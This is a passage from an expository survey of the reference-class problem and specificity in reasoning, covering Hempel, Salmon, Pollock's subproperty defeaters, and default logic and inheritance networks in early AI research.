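This gain is over a series of predictions, though. One in twenty days after a fall in the barometer stays dry, and the argument does not rule out that a given day is one of them. Dividing a class does not always bring a gain, either. Most of the doctor's thousand patients recover, both among those with the marker and among those without it, so if she only has to say "will recover" or "will not recover", she is right 600 times whether or not she uses the marker. The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 matters to her only when a decision, such as a bet, depends on the number.

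Reichenbach accepted that the weight of a single case depends on what a person knows. The death rate among 21-year-olds is a fact about the world, and it does not change when we learn that those with tuberculosis die more often. This knowledge only changes which rate we use for a particular person. He expected that, after some point, narrowing the class further would hardly alter the rate. Determinists think the rate must settle at 0 or 1, but Reichenbach's method does not require this, and he thought quantum mechanics showed otherwise.

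The philosopher of science Carl Hempel pointed out a formal defect in the rule in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (1968). The narrowest class with reliable statistics may differ between outcomes, and then the weights may not add up as probabilities should. Suppose a hospital knows that 70 per cent of patients with a marker recover completely, but has figures on partial recovery only for its patients as a whole, 40 per cent of whom recover partly. The rule gives a patient with the marker a 0.7 chance of complete recovery and a 0.4 chance of partial recovery. These add up to 1.1, but the total cannot exceed 1 because no patient can recover both completely and partly.

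### Laws that explain opposite outcomes

Hempel came to narrow classes through a problem about explanation. He thought that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected given certain laws and facts. Some explanations use laws without exceptions. For example, a rod expanded because it is copper, someone heated it, and all copper expands when heated. Other explanations use statistical laws, which state how probable an outcome is in a class.

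His best-known example concerns penicillin. Suppose that 10,000 people with a streptococcal infection take penicillin and 9,500 of them recover quickly. A hundred of the 10,000 have a strain that resists penicillin, and 96 of that hundred do not recover quickly. Jane Jones is one of the hundred. Because 95 per cent of streptococcal patients who take penicillin recover quickly, we should expect her to recover quickly. But because 96 per cent of those with a resistant strain do not, we should also expect her not to. Both arguments have true premises, so one of them would be available to explain whichever outcome occurred.

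Hempel called this statistical ambiguity. Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's ambiguity*, illustrates it with a Texan philosopher. If most Texans are millionaires and most philosophers are not, the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether the Texan philosopher is a millionaire. Laws without exceptions never lead to such a conflict, because valid deductions from true premises cannot contradict one another.

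Hempel thought the problem would remain even if we dropped the first argument because Jane did not recover quickly. He agreed that an explanation must be of something we take to have happened. But if Jane had recovered quickly, we could have explained that equally well from the same knowledge, so we have not shown that her slow recovery was to be expected. Nor could he reject every explanation that has a rival, because the argument from penicillin would then disqualify the argument from the resistant strain, which is plainly the better of the two.

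### The requirement of maximal specificity

Hempel's solution makes explanation relative to a set of sentences, K, that someone accepts at a given time. (Coffa objected to making explanation depend on a state of knowledge at all.) A proposed explanation might cite the fact that i is an F and the law that P(G|F) = r, where r is close to 1. It meets the requirement of maximal specificity only if, for every class narrower than F to which K assigns i, K contains a law that gives G the same probability, r, in that class. The only exception is for probabilities that follow from probability theory alone.

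The first explanation of what happened to Jane cites the class of streptococcal patients who took penicillin, in which the probability of quick recovery is 0.95. The explanation fails because K implies that she belongs to a narrower class, those with a resistant strain, in which the probability is 0.04.

The second explanation cites the patients with a resistant strain. The only more specific information K contains about Jane is that she did not recover quickly. Among patients with a resistant strain who did not recover quickly, the probability of not recovering quickly is 1 rather than 0.96. But this figure follows from the rules of probability alone, not from any facts about infections, so the exception covers it and the explanation meets the requirement.

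Hempel at first treated his requirement of maximal specificity as a rough substitute for total evidence. Nobody can work out the probability of an event given everything they know, and he hoped that a maximally specific law would usually give a close approximation. By 1968 he had decided that this confused two questions. If we ask how strongly to believe that Jane did not recover quickly, all our evidence matters, and since we already know that she did not, the answer is 1. If we ask how strongly the facts about her infection lead us to expect that outcome, the answer is 0.96, however sure we are of what happened. The requirement of total evidence applies to the first question and maximal specificity to the second. Hempel regarded Reichenbach's rule as an answer to the first, and as Reichenbach's own version of total evidence, because it requires people to consider everything they know and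 specifies which part to use.

The two rules also treat missing statistics differently. Suppose K includes the fact that Jane fell ill in winter but no statistics for winter patients. Reichenbach's rule lets us ignore the season, because there are no reliable statistics for the narrower class. By contrast, the explanation fails Hempel's original requirement, because K contains no law stating that the season makes no difference. Hempel's requirement applies to explanations and not to predictions, so a doctor can't use it to defend a probability of 0.9 for a patient whose outcome she doesn't know.

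### Why Hempel revised the requirement

Critics soon found narrow classes that would disqualify almost any explanation. W. C. Humphreys imagined that K also assigns the individual to a class with exactly four members. If Jane is one of four particular patients with resistant infections, the proportion of the four who do not recover quickly must be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. It cannot be 0.96, so the explanation fails. Ryszard Wójcicki considered a patient called Jones, about whom we know only that he had the infection and took penicillin. He formed the class of people who either have a condition that makes quick recovery very unlikely or are Jones. Adding one man to a large class leaves its rate of slow recovery at 96 per cent, and Jones belongs to it by definition. The requirement therefore rules out the ordinary explanation of why Jones recovered quickly and allows an explanation of why he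 did not.

Hempel replied that such classes cannot appear in a statistical law. A statistical law states what happens in the long run when a certain sort of event, such as an infection, keeps recurring, and being Jones is not a sort of event. He therefore set two conditions for any term in such a law. There must be no logical limit on how many things the term applies to, which excludes the class of four, and it must not be logically guaranteed to apply to a particular individual, which excludes "or are Jones". A class that happens to be small, or even empty, is acceptable.

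He conceded that these conditions were not enough. In 1968 he defined a "fleagaroo jump" as a jump that is either examined before the year 2000 and made by a flea, or not examined by then and made by a kangaroo. The term meets both conditions, but no number of short flea jumps would support the claim that 90 per cent of fleagaroo jumps are short.

Richard Grandy, then a graduate student at Princeton, found a flaw that does not involve named individuals. His example used only letters, so the numbers here are added for illustration. Among 910 patients, 90 recover quickly. Of the other 820, 10 are over seventy and 810 are seventy or younger.

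| Class | Recover quickly | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over seventy, or recover quickly | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Seventy or younger, or recover quickly | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose K assigns a patient to both classes. Ninety per cent of the first class recover quickly and 90 per cent of the second do not, so there are two conflicting explanations. Anyone in both classes must have recovered quickly, because a patient over seventy can be in the second class only by recovering quickly, and a younger patient can be in the first only by recovering quickly. The only narrower class to which K assigns the patient is therefore the class of those who recover quickly. The probability of quick recovery in that class is 1 by the rules of probability, so the exception applies and both explanations pass.

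The revised requirement covers only facts about i for which K has a law, and excludes any that logically settle the outcome. One combines as many of these facts as possible without settling the outcome. An explanation with probability r qualifies only if K gives the outcome probability r for every such combination, and also for every class narrower than F for which K has a figure. In Grandy's case, combining the two facts would settle the outcome, so each must be considered separately. Quick recovery has probability 0.9 in one class and 0.1 in the other, so neither explanation qualifies. The revision also answered Gerald Massey's complaint that the original required an unreasonable number of laws. For example, Jane's falling ill in winter now matters only if K has figures for winter patients.

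The condition on narrower classes deals with a subtler case. Suppose 95 per cent of patients treated with penicillin recover quickly. Only 10 per cent of those allergic to it do, but the rate is 95 per cent among allergic patients who also take a second drug. A patient with the allergy takes both drugs and recovers quickly. The general rate of 95 per cent happens to be right for this patient, but it does not explain the recovery, because it leaves out the allergy and the drug that overcame it.

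With this revision, Hempel could give a short proof that conflicting explanations never both qualify. If both did, K would have to contain each explanation's probability for the same outcome given the same combination of facts. Since K is consistent, the two probabilities would have to be equal.

### Salmon's homogeneous classes

Reichenbach's rule and Hempel's requirement both guard against classes that are too broad, but Wesley Salmon worried about classes that are too narrow. In his example, a man regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pill becomes pregnant, and the same is true of every narrower class of such men. Maximal specificity therefore does not rule out the pill as an explanation, even though it had nothing to do with his not becoming pregnant.

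Salmon proposed in 1971 dividing a class only by factors that change the probability of the outcome. A class that no such factor divides is homogeneous, and the right reference class is the broadest homogeneous class that the individual belongs to. For the man with the pills, that is the class of men. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes the procedure as splitting a mixed class into the largest homogeneous parts, which do not overlap and together make up the whole. Salmon also dropped Hempel's demand that an explained event be probable, so unlikely outcomes can be explained too.

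Suppose that, among the thousand patients, half of those with the marker and half of those without it have even file numbers, and that the recoveries in each group are also split evenly between even and odd numbers.

| | Even file number: recover | Odd file number: recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the marker | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% |
| Do not carry it | 255 of 450 | 255 of 450 | 56.7% |
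| All patients | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 60% |

The rate is 60 per cent among all the patients, but 90 per cent among those with the marker and 56.7 per cent among those without it, so the marker belongs in the description of the class. Dividing the patients by odd or even file number doesn't change the rates. The doctor should therefore stop at the hundred patients with the marker. Narrowing the class to the fifty who also have even file numbers would give the same 90 per cent from half as many cases.

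But she can't judge relevance from the bottom row alone. Suppose that 300 of 500 women and 300 of 500 men recover, but that among patients with the marker, all 50 women recover and only 40 of the 50 men do. Sex then makes no difference to the recovery rate among all 1,000 patients, but it makes a 20-point difference among those with the marker. A class is homogeneous only if no further fact, alone or combined with others, changes the rate.

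Real records rarely divide as neatly as those in the table. If, among patients with the marker, 46 of the 50 with even file numbers recovered and 44 of the 50 with odd ones did, the difference taken literally would make file numbers relevant. Salmon is concerned with long-run probability, so anyone with a finite set of records has to judge whether a difference would last. Fetzer argues that the difficulty is more basic, because a full enough description of any event fits only that event, and then no count of similar cases can show which of its features matter.

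Salmon and Reichenbach agree on the doctor's question. Thorn points out that anyone who has a different figure for part of a class knows that the class is not homogeneous, and so has to use the figure for the part. Salmon's and Reichenbach's criteria differ over explanation, and Salmon later found his own insufficient for it. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) recounts that he came to hold that an explanation must include causes as well, because different arrangements of causes can produce exactly the same statistical relations. Prediction does not require causes, since the marker can be evidence of recovery without causing it.

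### A proof that maximally specific laws do not conflict

Vityaev's *Solution of the Hempel's statistical ambiguity problem and Causal AI* (July 2026) offers a formal solution to Hempel's problem. He takes from Salmon, Coffa and Fetzer's refinements the idea that a maximally specific law mentions all and only the properties whose presence or absence made a difference to the outcome. To make this exact, he uses Nancy Cartwright's account of causes as factors that raise the probability of their effects against a background of other factors. His *Mathematics of natural Intelligence* (2025) gives an earlier version of the theorem, with full definitions.

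In that version, a rule leads from a list of conditions to an outcome, and each condition or outcome is the presence or absence of a property. The probability of the rule is the probability of the outcome given the conditions. A rule counts as causal if leaving out any one or more of its conditions lowers its probability. One starts with no conditions, where the probability is the overall rate, and adds conditions that raise it until nothing raises it further. The maximally specific rule for an outcome is the rule with the highest probability reachable in this way. For recovery among the thousand patients, one starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.9 by adding the marker. Adding the file number does not raise the probability, so it is left out.

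Suppose someone applies maximally specific rules to the known facts about an individual, adds the conclusions to those facts and applies the rules again. Vityaev proved that if the original facts can all hold together, the conclusions never contradict the facts or one another. The central idea of the proof is that a rule cannot be maximally specific if it predicts an outcome that never occurs alongside the known facts. Excluding the cases in which all those facts hold would remove only failures of the rule and raise its success rate, so some further condition would raise the rule's probability. In the penicillin example, quick recovery is more probable for patients without a resistant strain (about 95.9 per cent) than for treated patients in general (95 per cent). The maximally specific rule for quick recovery therefore requires that the strain not be resistant, and it does not apply to Jane.

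Vityaev writes that neither Hempel nor his followers had proved consistency. Hempel's short 1968 argument did prove it for two explanations of a single outcome, but the new theorem also covers chains of predictions, in which one conclusion becomes a premise for the next. Vityaev and Odintsov had earlier proved a similar result in *How to predict consistently?* for laws that connect arbitrary combinations of statements.

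The 2025 version assumes a finite collection of objects, each with a probability above zero, and at least one that fits all the known facts. It also assumes that the probability of every combination of properties is given. This second assumption doesn't hold for someone who has survival rates for two of Jones's age bands but not for their overlap, or who has to estimate rates from a small sample.

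Consistent predictions can also be poor. Suppose the marker is the only property on record. Among patients without it, the probability of not recovering is 390/900, or about 0.433, which is higher than the overall 0.4. By the 2025 definitions, "no marker, so no recovery" is therefore the maximally specific rule for not recovering, while the rule for recovery requires the marker. These rules predict that a patient without the marker will not recover, although most such patients do. Vityaev and Mantsivoda (2025), in *Don't Forget Imagination!*, avoid predictions like this by keeping only rules with a high probability, but then no rule applies to this patient. Direct inference from the class of patients without the marker gives him a 0.567 chance of recovery.

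## The view that the rule belongs to statistical inference and a few other kinds of reasoning

Reichenbach and Hempel proposed their rules for statistics. The American philosopher John Pollock included the preference for narrower classes in a general theory of defeasible reasoning, which also covers perception, memory, induction and testimony. He implemented the theory in a computer system called OSCAR. Pollock thought that the preference applies to statistical inference and a few other kinds of reasoning, and he saw no reason to extend it to all defeasible reasoning.

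### The statistical syllogism and its defeater

Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, gives the statistical syllogism an exact form. With R for the reference class and T for the target class, it is:

If r > 0.5, then "c ∈ R and prob(T|R) ≥ r" is a defeasible reason for believing "c ∈ T".

The higher r is, the stronger the reason. If the probability is exactly 0.5, members of R are as likely to lack the property as to have it, and there is no reason to believe either. *The Paradox of the Preface* (1986) explains that Pollock's prob measures roughly what proportion of the physically possible Rs would be Ts, rather than counting actual cases. A fair coin therefore has a 0.5 probability of landing heads even if someone flips it once and then destroys it. Recorded frequencies are still the usual evidence for such probabilities.

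The inference fails if one also knows that c belongs to a further class H, and that

prob(T|R and H) ≠ prob(T|R).

Pollock calls this a subproperty defeater, and he classes it as undercutting rather than rebutting.

Suppose that 90 per cent of birds fly, and all you know about some animal is that it is a bird. You may conclude that it flies. Then you learn that it lives in a shelter where only 50 per cent of the birds fly. You can no longer rely on the 90 per cent figure, and the shelter's figure does not support a conclusion either way because it is not above 0.5, so you should have no belief about whether this bird flies. If only 30 per cent of the shelter's birds flew, a second statistical syllogism would support the conclusion that this one does not, since 70 per cent do not. But that would be a separate inference with its own premises, and the first would fail whether or not anyone drew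 it.

Pollock needs the undercutting defeater even when the second inference is available. Without it, there would be two arguments with opposite conclusions, one based on a probability of 0.9 and the other on 0.7, and each would rebut the other. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) recommends withholding belief when the two arguments are equally strong, as one would if two equally reliable friends disagreed about whether it was raining. If one friend is significantly more reliable, Pollock thinks we should believe that friend. So if the two statistics merely competed, the general one would win, and you would conclude that the shelter bird flies. With the undercutting defeater, the shelter's figure undercuts the inference from birds in general, and not the other way around.

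Pollock's example is a topology textbook by an eminent topologist. A theorem stated in such a book is very probably true. But the theorem in question is in chapter 5, and a reviewer has found a subtle error early in that chapter that affects many of the later theorems. The review places the theorem in a class whose members are much less likely to be true, though it does not show that the theorem is false.

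The same defeater explains what is wrong with the gambler's fallacy. Before someone tosses a fair coin six times, the probability that at least one toss will land tails is 63/64, which is a strong reason to believe that one will. If that reason still held after the first five tosses landed heads, one could conclude that the sixth will land tails. But among series of six tosses that begin with five heads, the probability that at least one toss lands tails is only 1/2. This defeats the earlier inference and supports no prediction about the last toss.

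### A limited requirement of total evidence

Pollock described the defeater as a kind of total evidence requirement, because it makes people reason from "the most comprehensive facts regarding which we know the requisite probabilities". Since it covers only facts for which we know the probabilities, it is less demanding than Carnap's rule and closer to Reichenbach's view. If the shelter bird is also grey, and you have no figure for grey birds in shelters, its colour does not defeat your inference.

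Pollock had a practical reason for not asking for more. He repeats a calculation by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who counted the probabilities of single beliefs given combinations of the others for someone with just 300 beliefs. There are about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Nobody could store them all, and people can rarely use the probability calculus to work out the missing ones from those they have.

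If the requirement is treated as a source of defeaters, people also don't have to survey everything they know before they draw a conclusion, because they can withdraw it later. Pollock, in *Epistemology and Probability* (1983), calls a belief justified if the person has an adequate reason for it and no defeater immediately to hand. It is objectively justified only if no amount of further reasoning from the person's other justified beliefs would defeat it. Suppose a doctor knows that most patients recover but few with a certain marker do. She has read that her patient has the marker, but has not connected the two facts. Her belief that the patient will recover, based on the general rate, may be justified, but it is not objectively justified. Once she connects the facts, she has to give the belief up. If the laboratory then reports that it mixed up the blood samples, she loses her reason for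 thinking that the patient has the marker and can go back to the general rate.

### Any difference, or only a lower probability

Pollock did not always state the defeater in the same way. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, the narrower class defeats the general inference only if the probability there is lower. In the 2001 paper, any difference is enough, and *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) reports the same version from a book he published in 1990. For the bird in the shelter, both versions lead to the same belief:

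| Shelter birds that fly | Inference from "90% of birds fly", if any difference defeats | The same inference, if only a lower figure defeats | What to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Fails | Stands | It flies, for a stronger reason |
| 70% | Fails | Fails | It flies, for a weaker reason |
| 50% | Fails | Fails | Nothing either way |
| 30% | Fails | Fails | It does not fly |

When 95 per cent of the shelter's birds fly, the 1986 version leaves two arguments for the same conclusion. This makes no practical difference, because Pollock denies that two arguments can support a conclusion more strongly than the stronger one alone.

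Under both versions, a tiny difference between the statistics can defeat an inference. If 89.9 per cent of the shelter's birds fly, the inference from birds in general fails, which may seem too strict. Pollock replied that little is lost, because the shelter's figure supports the same conclusion only very slightly less strongly.

The two versions give different results when you know that the probability for the narrower class differs but not whether it is higher or lower. If the keeper tells you only that the probability for birds in the shelter is not 0.9, the 2001 version requires you to give up the belief that this bird flies, and the 1986 version lets you keep it. If the probabilities were actual frequencies, the 2001 version would block almost every such inference. In a shelter with seven birds, the proportion that fly can't be exactly 90 per cent. Humphreys's class of four raised the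 same problem for Hempel. But Pollock's probabilities cover possible cases as well as actual ones, so the probability for such a shelter can still be 0.9.

The 1986 version seems more natural for belief, since a higher figure does not threaten the conclusion. But when we assign a probability, a higher figure changes it just as a lower one does, as happened with the patient with the marker. Direct inference therefore needs a defeater that applies whenever the figures differ, whichever version is right for the statistical syllogism.

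### Why the properties must be projectible

Pollock found that the statistical syllogism does not work for every property. In 1983 he discussed an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, in which five horses run a race with 25 possible finishing orders. Horse 1 wins in 24 of them. If the orders are equally likely, horse 1 has a 0.96 probability of winning, and it seems reasonable to believe that it will win. But any other set of 24 orders is just as likely to include the actual one. There are 25 sets of this size, each leaving out a different order, and the actual order cannot be in all of them. As with the lottery tickets, the arguments defeat one another, including the argument that horse 1 will win.

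Pollock showed that a similar construction can be used against any conclusion with a probability below 1. Suppose a patient has a 0.9 chance of recovering, and someone in another room tosses a coin four times. For each of the 16 possible sequences of heads and tails, consider the statement that either the patient will not recover or the coin did not produce that sequence. Each statement is false only if the patient recovers and the coin produced that sequence, so its probability is 1 − 0.9/16, or about 0.94. But the coin must have produced one of the sequences, so the 16 statements, each more probable than recovery, together imply that the patient will not recover. An unrestricted statistical syllogism would therefore never justify believing anything merely probable.

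To solve this, Pollock required the target property to be projectible with respect to the reference class, meaning that it supports generalisation from observed cases to new ones. Properties formed by joining projectible ones with "or" are not usually projectible, so the syllogism gives no reason to believe the 16 statements about the patient and the coin, or that the result of the race will be in some arbitrary set of 24 orders. "Will win" is projectible, so the argument for horse 1 still works. This makes the rule depend on how people describe things, because "horse 1 will win" is equivalent to saying that one of a certain 24 orders will occur. Pollock replied that nobody has to express it that way.

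Reference classes need a restriction too, since otherwise anyone could defeat any inference by constructing a narrower class. Thorn imagines a dachshund called Flint. Seventy per cent of dachshunds live at least twelve years, so the probability that Flint will do so seems to be 0.7. But Flint also belongs to a narrower class, which consists of him and all the dachshunds that die before the age of twelve. If there are 100 dachshunds, this class has 30 members if Flint dies young, and none of them reaches twelve. If he doesn't, it has 31 members, and only he reaches twelve. So at most one in 31 members lives twelve years. The same method can also give the opposite result, since Flint and the dachshunds that do live twelve years form a class in which at least 70 in 71 reach that age.

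Pollock would exclude both classes as unprojectible. Thorn complains that neither Pollock nor Henry Kyburg, the philosopher who first noticed the problem, gave a criterion for which properties are projectible, and that they appealed to projectibility whenever they needed it to answer a counterexample. One counterexample, which Thorn adapts from Pollock, concerns a sea tortoise called Herman. At least 90 per cent of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises. Even if no sea tortoise flies, at least 9 in 11 of the creatures that are either birds or sea tortoises can fly. Someone who knew nothing about whether sea tortoises fly could therefore conclude that Herman very probably does. "Bird or sea tortoise" seems to be the wrong sort of class, but Pollock's theory does not explain why.

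Thorn's explanation starts from an assumption behind every direct inference, that the individual is as likely to have the property as a member of the class picked at random. This is reasonable only if we know of no relevant difference between the individual and the other members. We do know of one between the sea tortoises, including Herman, and the rest of the combined class. If we remove the sea tortoises, we know that at least 90 per cent of the remaining creatures fly. If we removed an equally large group about which we knew nothing special, we could be sure of only 80 per cent.

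Flint's case requires a further condition. For Thorn, a statistic is relevant to an individual only if it can be justified without a description that sets the individual apart from the rest of the class in this sense. We can work out the figure of one in 31 only by considering Flint separately, because we know that all the others die young and we don't know this about him. The figure is therefore irrelevant to Flint and can neither support nor defeat a conclusion about him. A breeder could establish the rate of 70 per cent for dachshunds without singling Flint out, so that figure is relevant. Asking a friend to do the calculation doesn't get round the condition. If we know how the friend arrived at one in 31, Thorn gives the original evidence priority over the friend's word.

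This is an improvement for direct inference because it replaces an unexplained feature of properties with a question about what a person knows. It does not help with the horses. Each set of 24 finishing orders has a probability of 0.96, and assigning that probability to all of them creates no contradiction. The contradiction appears only when someone moves from probabilities to beliefs, and Pollock still needs a restriction on target properties for that step.

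### Tweety and early research in artificial intelligence

In the 1980s and early 1990s, several researchers in artificial intelligence, including David Touretzky and David Poole, proposed rules of specificity for defeasible reasoning in general. Their versions differed but shared the idea that when two arguments conflict, the one based on more information defeats the other. This would make specificity a third kind of defeat, alongside rebutting and undercutting.

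Pollock thought that these researchers had been misled into supposing that something like subproperty defeat operated throughout defeasible reasoning, because so many of their early examples were statistical syllogisms. The usual example was Tweety, the bird that turns out to be a penguin. Pollock read it as a statistical syllogism from the premise that most birds fly to the conclusion that Tweety does. Penguins do not fly, so learning that Tweety is a penguin supplies a subproperty defeater, and a second syllogism supports the conclusion that Tweety does not fly. Pollock knew of no intuitive example of specificity that did not come from a total evidence requirement on some special kind of inference, and he classed all those cases as undercutting. In a later survey of the field, he called AI researchers' accounts "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve".

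Pollock's list of special kinds of reasoning includes the statistical syllogism and direct inference. He also included some legal reasoning and some deontic reasoning (reasoning about what people ought to do), because the logician Donald Nute pointed out that they have a similar requirement. Pollock proposed to give them subproperty defeaters of their own.

The concession is a bigger problem for Pollock than his brief mention suggests. A legal rule is not a frequency, so a difference in probability within a narrower class can't explain why a specific rule prevails over a general one. Either the preference for specificity has several unrelated justifications, or it has one that extends beyond statistics, and Pollock did not say which. The concession also makes his view harder to test, since he could treat any new example of specificity as another special kind of inference. Even the Tweety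 example is doubtful, because if "birds fly" is a default and not a statistic, the argument about Tweety need not be a statistical syllogism.

### Spohn's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made a more general criticism in a 2002 comparison of Pollock's theory with his own. Spohn's theory uses ranking functions, which grade how firmly a person disbelieves each possibility, and he thought it set a standard for rational belief. Pollock's theory describes rules that a reasoner can follow step by step. Spohn argued that Pollock had no theoretical justification for the basic rules, and so no independent way to determine which rules are admissible. He added that ranking functions could reproduce many of the results that made Pollock's theory attractive.

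Pollock says that the ultimate test of a theory of how arguments defeat one another is whether it endorses the reasoning that people intuitively find correct. In 1983 he admitted that his only reason so far for accepting the statistical syllogism was that it seemed to work, but he then reported that he could derive the principles of induction from it, together with related rules and a theory of direct inference. The derivation carries the syllogism's restriction to projectible properties over to induction, which needs exactly that restriction. This is some evidence that Pollock chose the right restriction, but it does not give the syllogism the independent justification that Spohn wanted, because the derivation assumes the syllogism.

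Spohn's objection does not make the subproperty defeater less plausible when intuitions agree, as they do about the patient with the marker, but it leaves the doctor without an explanation of why she should prefer 0.9 to 0.6. It is a stronger objection to Pollock's claim that specificity is confined to a few kinds of reasoning. His main evidence was that he had never come across an intuitive counterexample. He had no further standard by which to show that someone who finds specificity equally compelling in arguments unrelated to statistics is mistaken.

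## The view that specific defaults override general ones everywhere

The artificial intelligence researchers whom Pollock accused of generalising from statistical examples thought their subject was different from statistics. *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (Reiter and Criscuolo 1980) distinguishes two senses of "most". "Most voters prefer Carter" is only about a majority, and nobody would assume from it that a voter called Maureen prefers Carter. "Most birds fly" also describes a normal bird, and people readily assume that a bird called Polly flies unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Only the second sentence still sounds right when "most" is replaced with "typically". Reiter and Criscuolo were interested in statements of this second kind, and they found that the obvious way of formalising them gave unacceptable results in cases like Tweety the penguin.

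### Two sets of conclusions about one penguin

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic for reasoning with incomplete information. It treats "birds fly" as a default, a rule of inference that lets anyone who believes something is a bird conclude that it flies, as long as this is consistent with everything else they believe. Starting from the known facts and applying defaults until no more apply produces a set of beliefs called an extension. Default logic counts every extension as acceptable.

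Suppose that Tweety is a penguin and all penguins are birds, and that by default birds fly and penguins do not. If we apply the default about birds first, we conclude that Tweety flies. We then can't apply the default about penguins, because its conclusion contradicts what we now believe. If we start with the default about penguins, we conclude that Tweety does not fly, and we can't apply the default about birds. So there are two extensions, and the logic provides no basis for preferring either. Reiter and Criscuolo gave an example with the same pattern. University students are typically adults, and adults typically have jobs, but university students typically do not. They called the extension in which a student has a job "intuitively unacceptable".

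They solved this by writing the exception into the general rule. A bird flies if it is consistent to suppose both that it flies and that it is not a penguin. This gives the right answer for Tweety, but someone has to find every such conflict and rewrite the general rule for emus, ostriches and other flightless birds. Poole (1990), in *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief*, points out that the rewritten rule can also fail when nobody knows which individual is the exception. Suppose that Tweety and Polly are birds and that one of them is an emu. We can consistently suppose that Tweety is not the emu, and we can consistently suppose that Polly is not, so the rule leads us to conclude that both fly.

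Poole also gave a general argument for specificity. Whenever "emus do not fly" applies to something, "birds fly" applies to it too, so unless the specific default takes priority, we can never use it to conclude that an emu does not fly. Since this argument doesn't rely on frequencies, it could apply to regulations and instructions as well as to birds. But even without priority, the default about emus would have some use, because it would stop us from concluding that emus fly. To go further and conclude that they do not fly, we have to assume that whoever stated the specific default had the general one in mind and meant to make an exception to it, which is reasonable for rules that people write deliberately.

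### Poole's comparison of explanations

In *On the Comparison of Theories*, Poole (1985) made the preference for specific defaults part of the logic instead of rewriting general rules by hand. He treats a set of defaults as a theory that explains a conclusion. "Birds fly" explains why Tweety would fly, and "penguins do not fly" explains why Tweety would not. He compares two explanations by considering the other circumstances in which each would work.

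For this purpose, Poole separates necessary facts, which hold in every case we might consider, from contingent facts, which happen to hold in this one. That penguins are birds is necessary, and that Tweety is a penguin is contingent. Suppose that a theory D₁ explains a conclusion g₁, and a theory D₂ explains g₂. The first explanation is more general than the second if there is a possible fact F such that, given the necessary facts,

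- F and D₁ together imply g₁,
- F and D₂ together do not imply g₂, and
- F and D₂ together do not imply g₁.

The third condition rules out trivial choices of F, such as g₁ itself. If one explanation is more general than another but not vice versa, we should prefer the less general one.

In the penguin case, let F be the fact that Tweety is a bird. Given only F, "birds fly" implies that Tweety flies, but "penguins do not fly" implies nothing about Tweety, so the bird explanation is more general. To show the reverse, we would need a fact that makes the penguin explanation work but not the bird explanation. "Tweety is a penguin" is not such a fact, because penguins are necessarily birds and the bird explanation works too. "Tweety does not fly" fails the third condition. The penguin explanation is therefore more specific, and we should conclude that Tweety does not fly. If neither explanation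 is more specific, as with a Quaker who is also a Republican, the rule does not determine which to accept.

Poole admits that the definition can give an odd result when two conflicts occur together. His example is abstract, but a bet can illustrate it. Tweety is a penguin and Fred is a student, and the rule correctly favours the conclusions that Tweety does not fly and that Fred has no job. Suppose Ann wins the bet if both conclusions are true, and Bob wins if both are false. Ann should win, but the rule doesn't favour the explanation for her win. The possible fact that Tweety is a penguin and Fred has no job makes her explanation work but not Bob's, so hers counts as more general than his, even though his also counts as more general than hers.

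The division between necessary and contingent facts is essential for determining which of two classes is narrower. Poole's 1990 paper compares two statements about a bird called Edna. One is that Edna is an emu and that, if she is an emu, she is a bird. The other is that Edna is a bird and that, if she is a bird, she is an emu. These are logically equivalent, because each is true exactly when Edna is both, so such facts about Edna alone are not enough to work out whether emus or birds are the narrower class.

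He then imagines a computer system with the defaults that professors are sedentary and that runners are not. A user adds that all the professors where she lives happen to be runners, and that Maria is one of these professors. Professors are now the narrower class, but Poole thinks we should not conclude that Maria is sedentary, because whoever wrote the default about professors was not thinking of professors who run. By contrast, if 70 per cent of the professors where Maria lives are sedentary, this statistic already reflects the fact that they run, whether or not the person who compiled it knew this.

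### Inheritance networks

*A Clash of Intuitions*, by Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, discusses a different approach, in which the defaults form a diagram. A positive link leads from an individual to a class it belongs to, or from one class to another that normally includes its members. A negative link means "is not" or "are normally not". Conclusions come from paths, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Inheritance Networks* defines as sequences of links in which only the last may be negative. Touretzky and colleagues let subclasses override the classes above them because statements about subclasses can take account of exceptional cases.

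Their main example is Clyde, a royal elephant. Elephants are grey by default, but royal elephants are not. Some early programs resolved such conflicts by choosing the shortest path of links. This works until someone adds a true but redundant link from Clyde directly to "elephant", which makes the path from Clyde through "elephant" to "grey" as short as the path through "royal elephant" to "not grey". Touretzky's theory ignores path length. Because "royal elephant" lies on a path from Clyde to "elephant", its link to "not grey" overrides the link from "elephant" to "grey".

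In these networks, one class can count as more specific than another even if its members belong to the other only normally, not always. For example, university students are normally adults, so what is normal for students overrides what is normal for adults, even though a few students are children.

Researchers disagreed about when one path should override another. Suppose that Clyde is also an African elephant. Touretzky's original rule then gives no definite answer about his colour, because the path from Clyde through "African elephant" to "elephant" does not pass through "royal elephant". Erik Sandewall thought this was too strict, since African elephants are grey only because elephants are. On his view, royal elephants should still be the exception, so Clyde is not grey. Touretzky and colleagues replied with a network of the same shape, in which George is a marine and a chaplain. Marines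 and chaplains are typically men, men typically drink beer, and chaplains typically do not. It is much less clear that George does not drink beer. They suggest that the most useful missing fact is how many marines drink beer. If so, the shape of the network isn't enough to settle the question but a statistic might be, which gives some support to Pollock's diagnosis.

Schlechta and Makinson (1992), in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance*, found that the rival definitions shared only a few principles: a contradiction in one part of a network should not spread to the rest, more specific information should override more general information, and when two pieces of information conflict and neither is more specific, neither should prevail. Many incompatible theories satisfy all of these principles.

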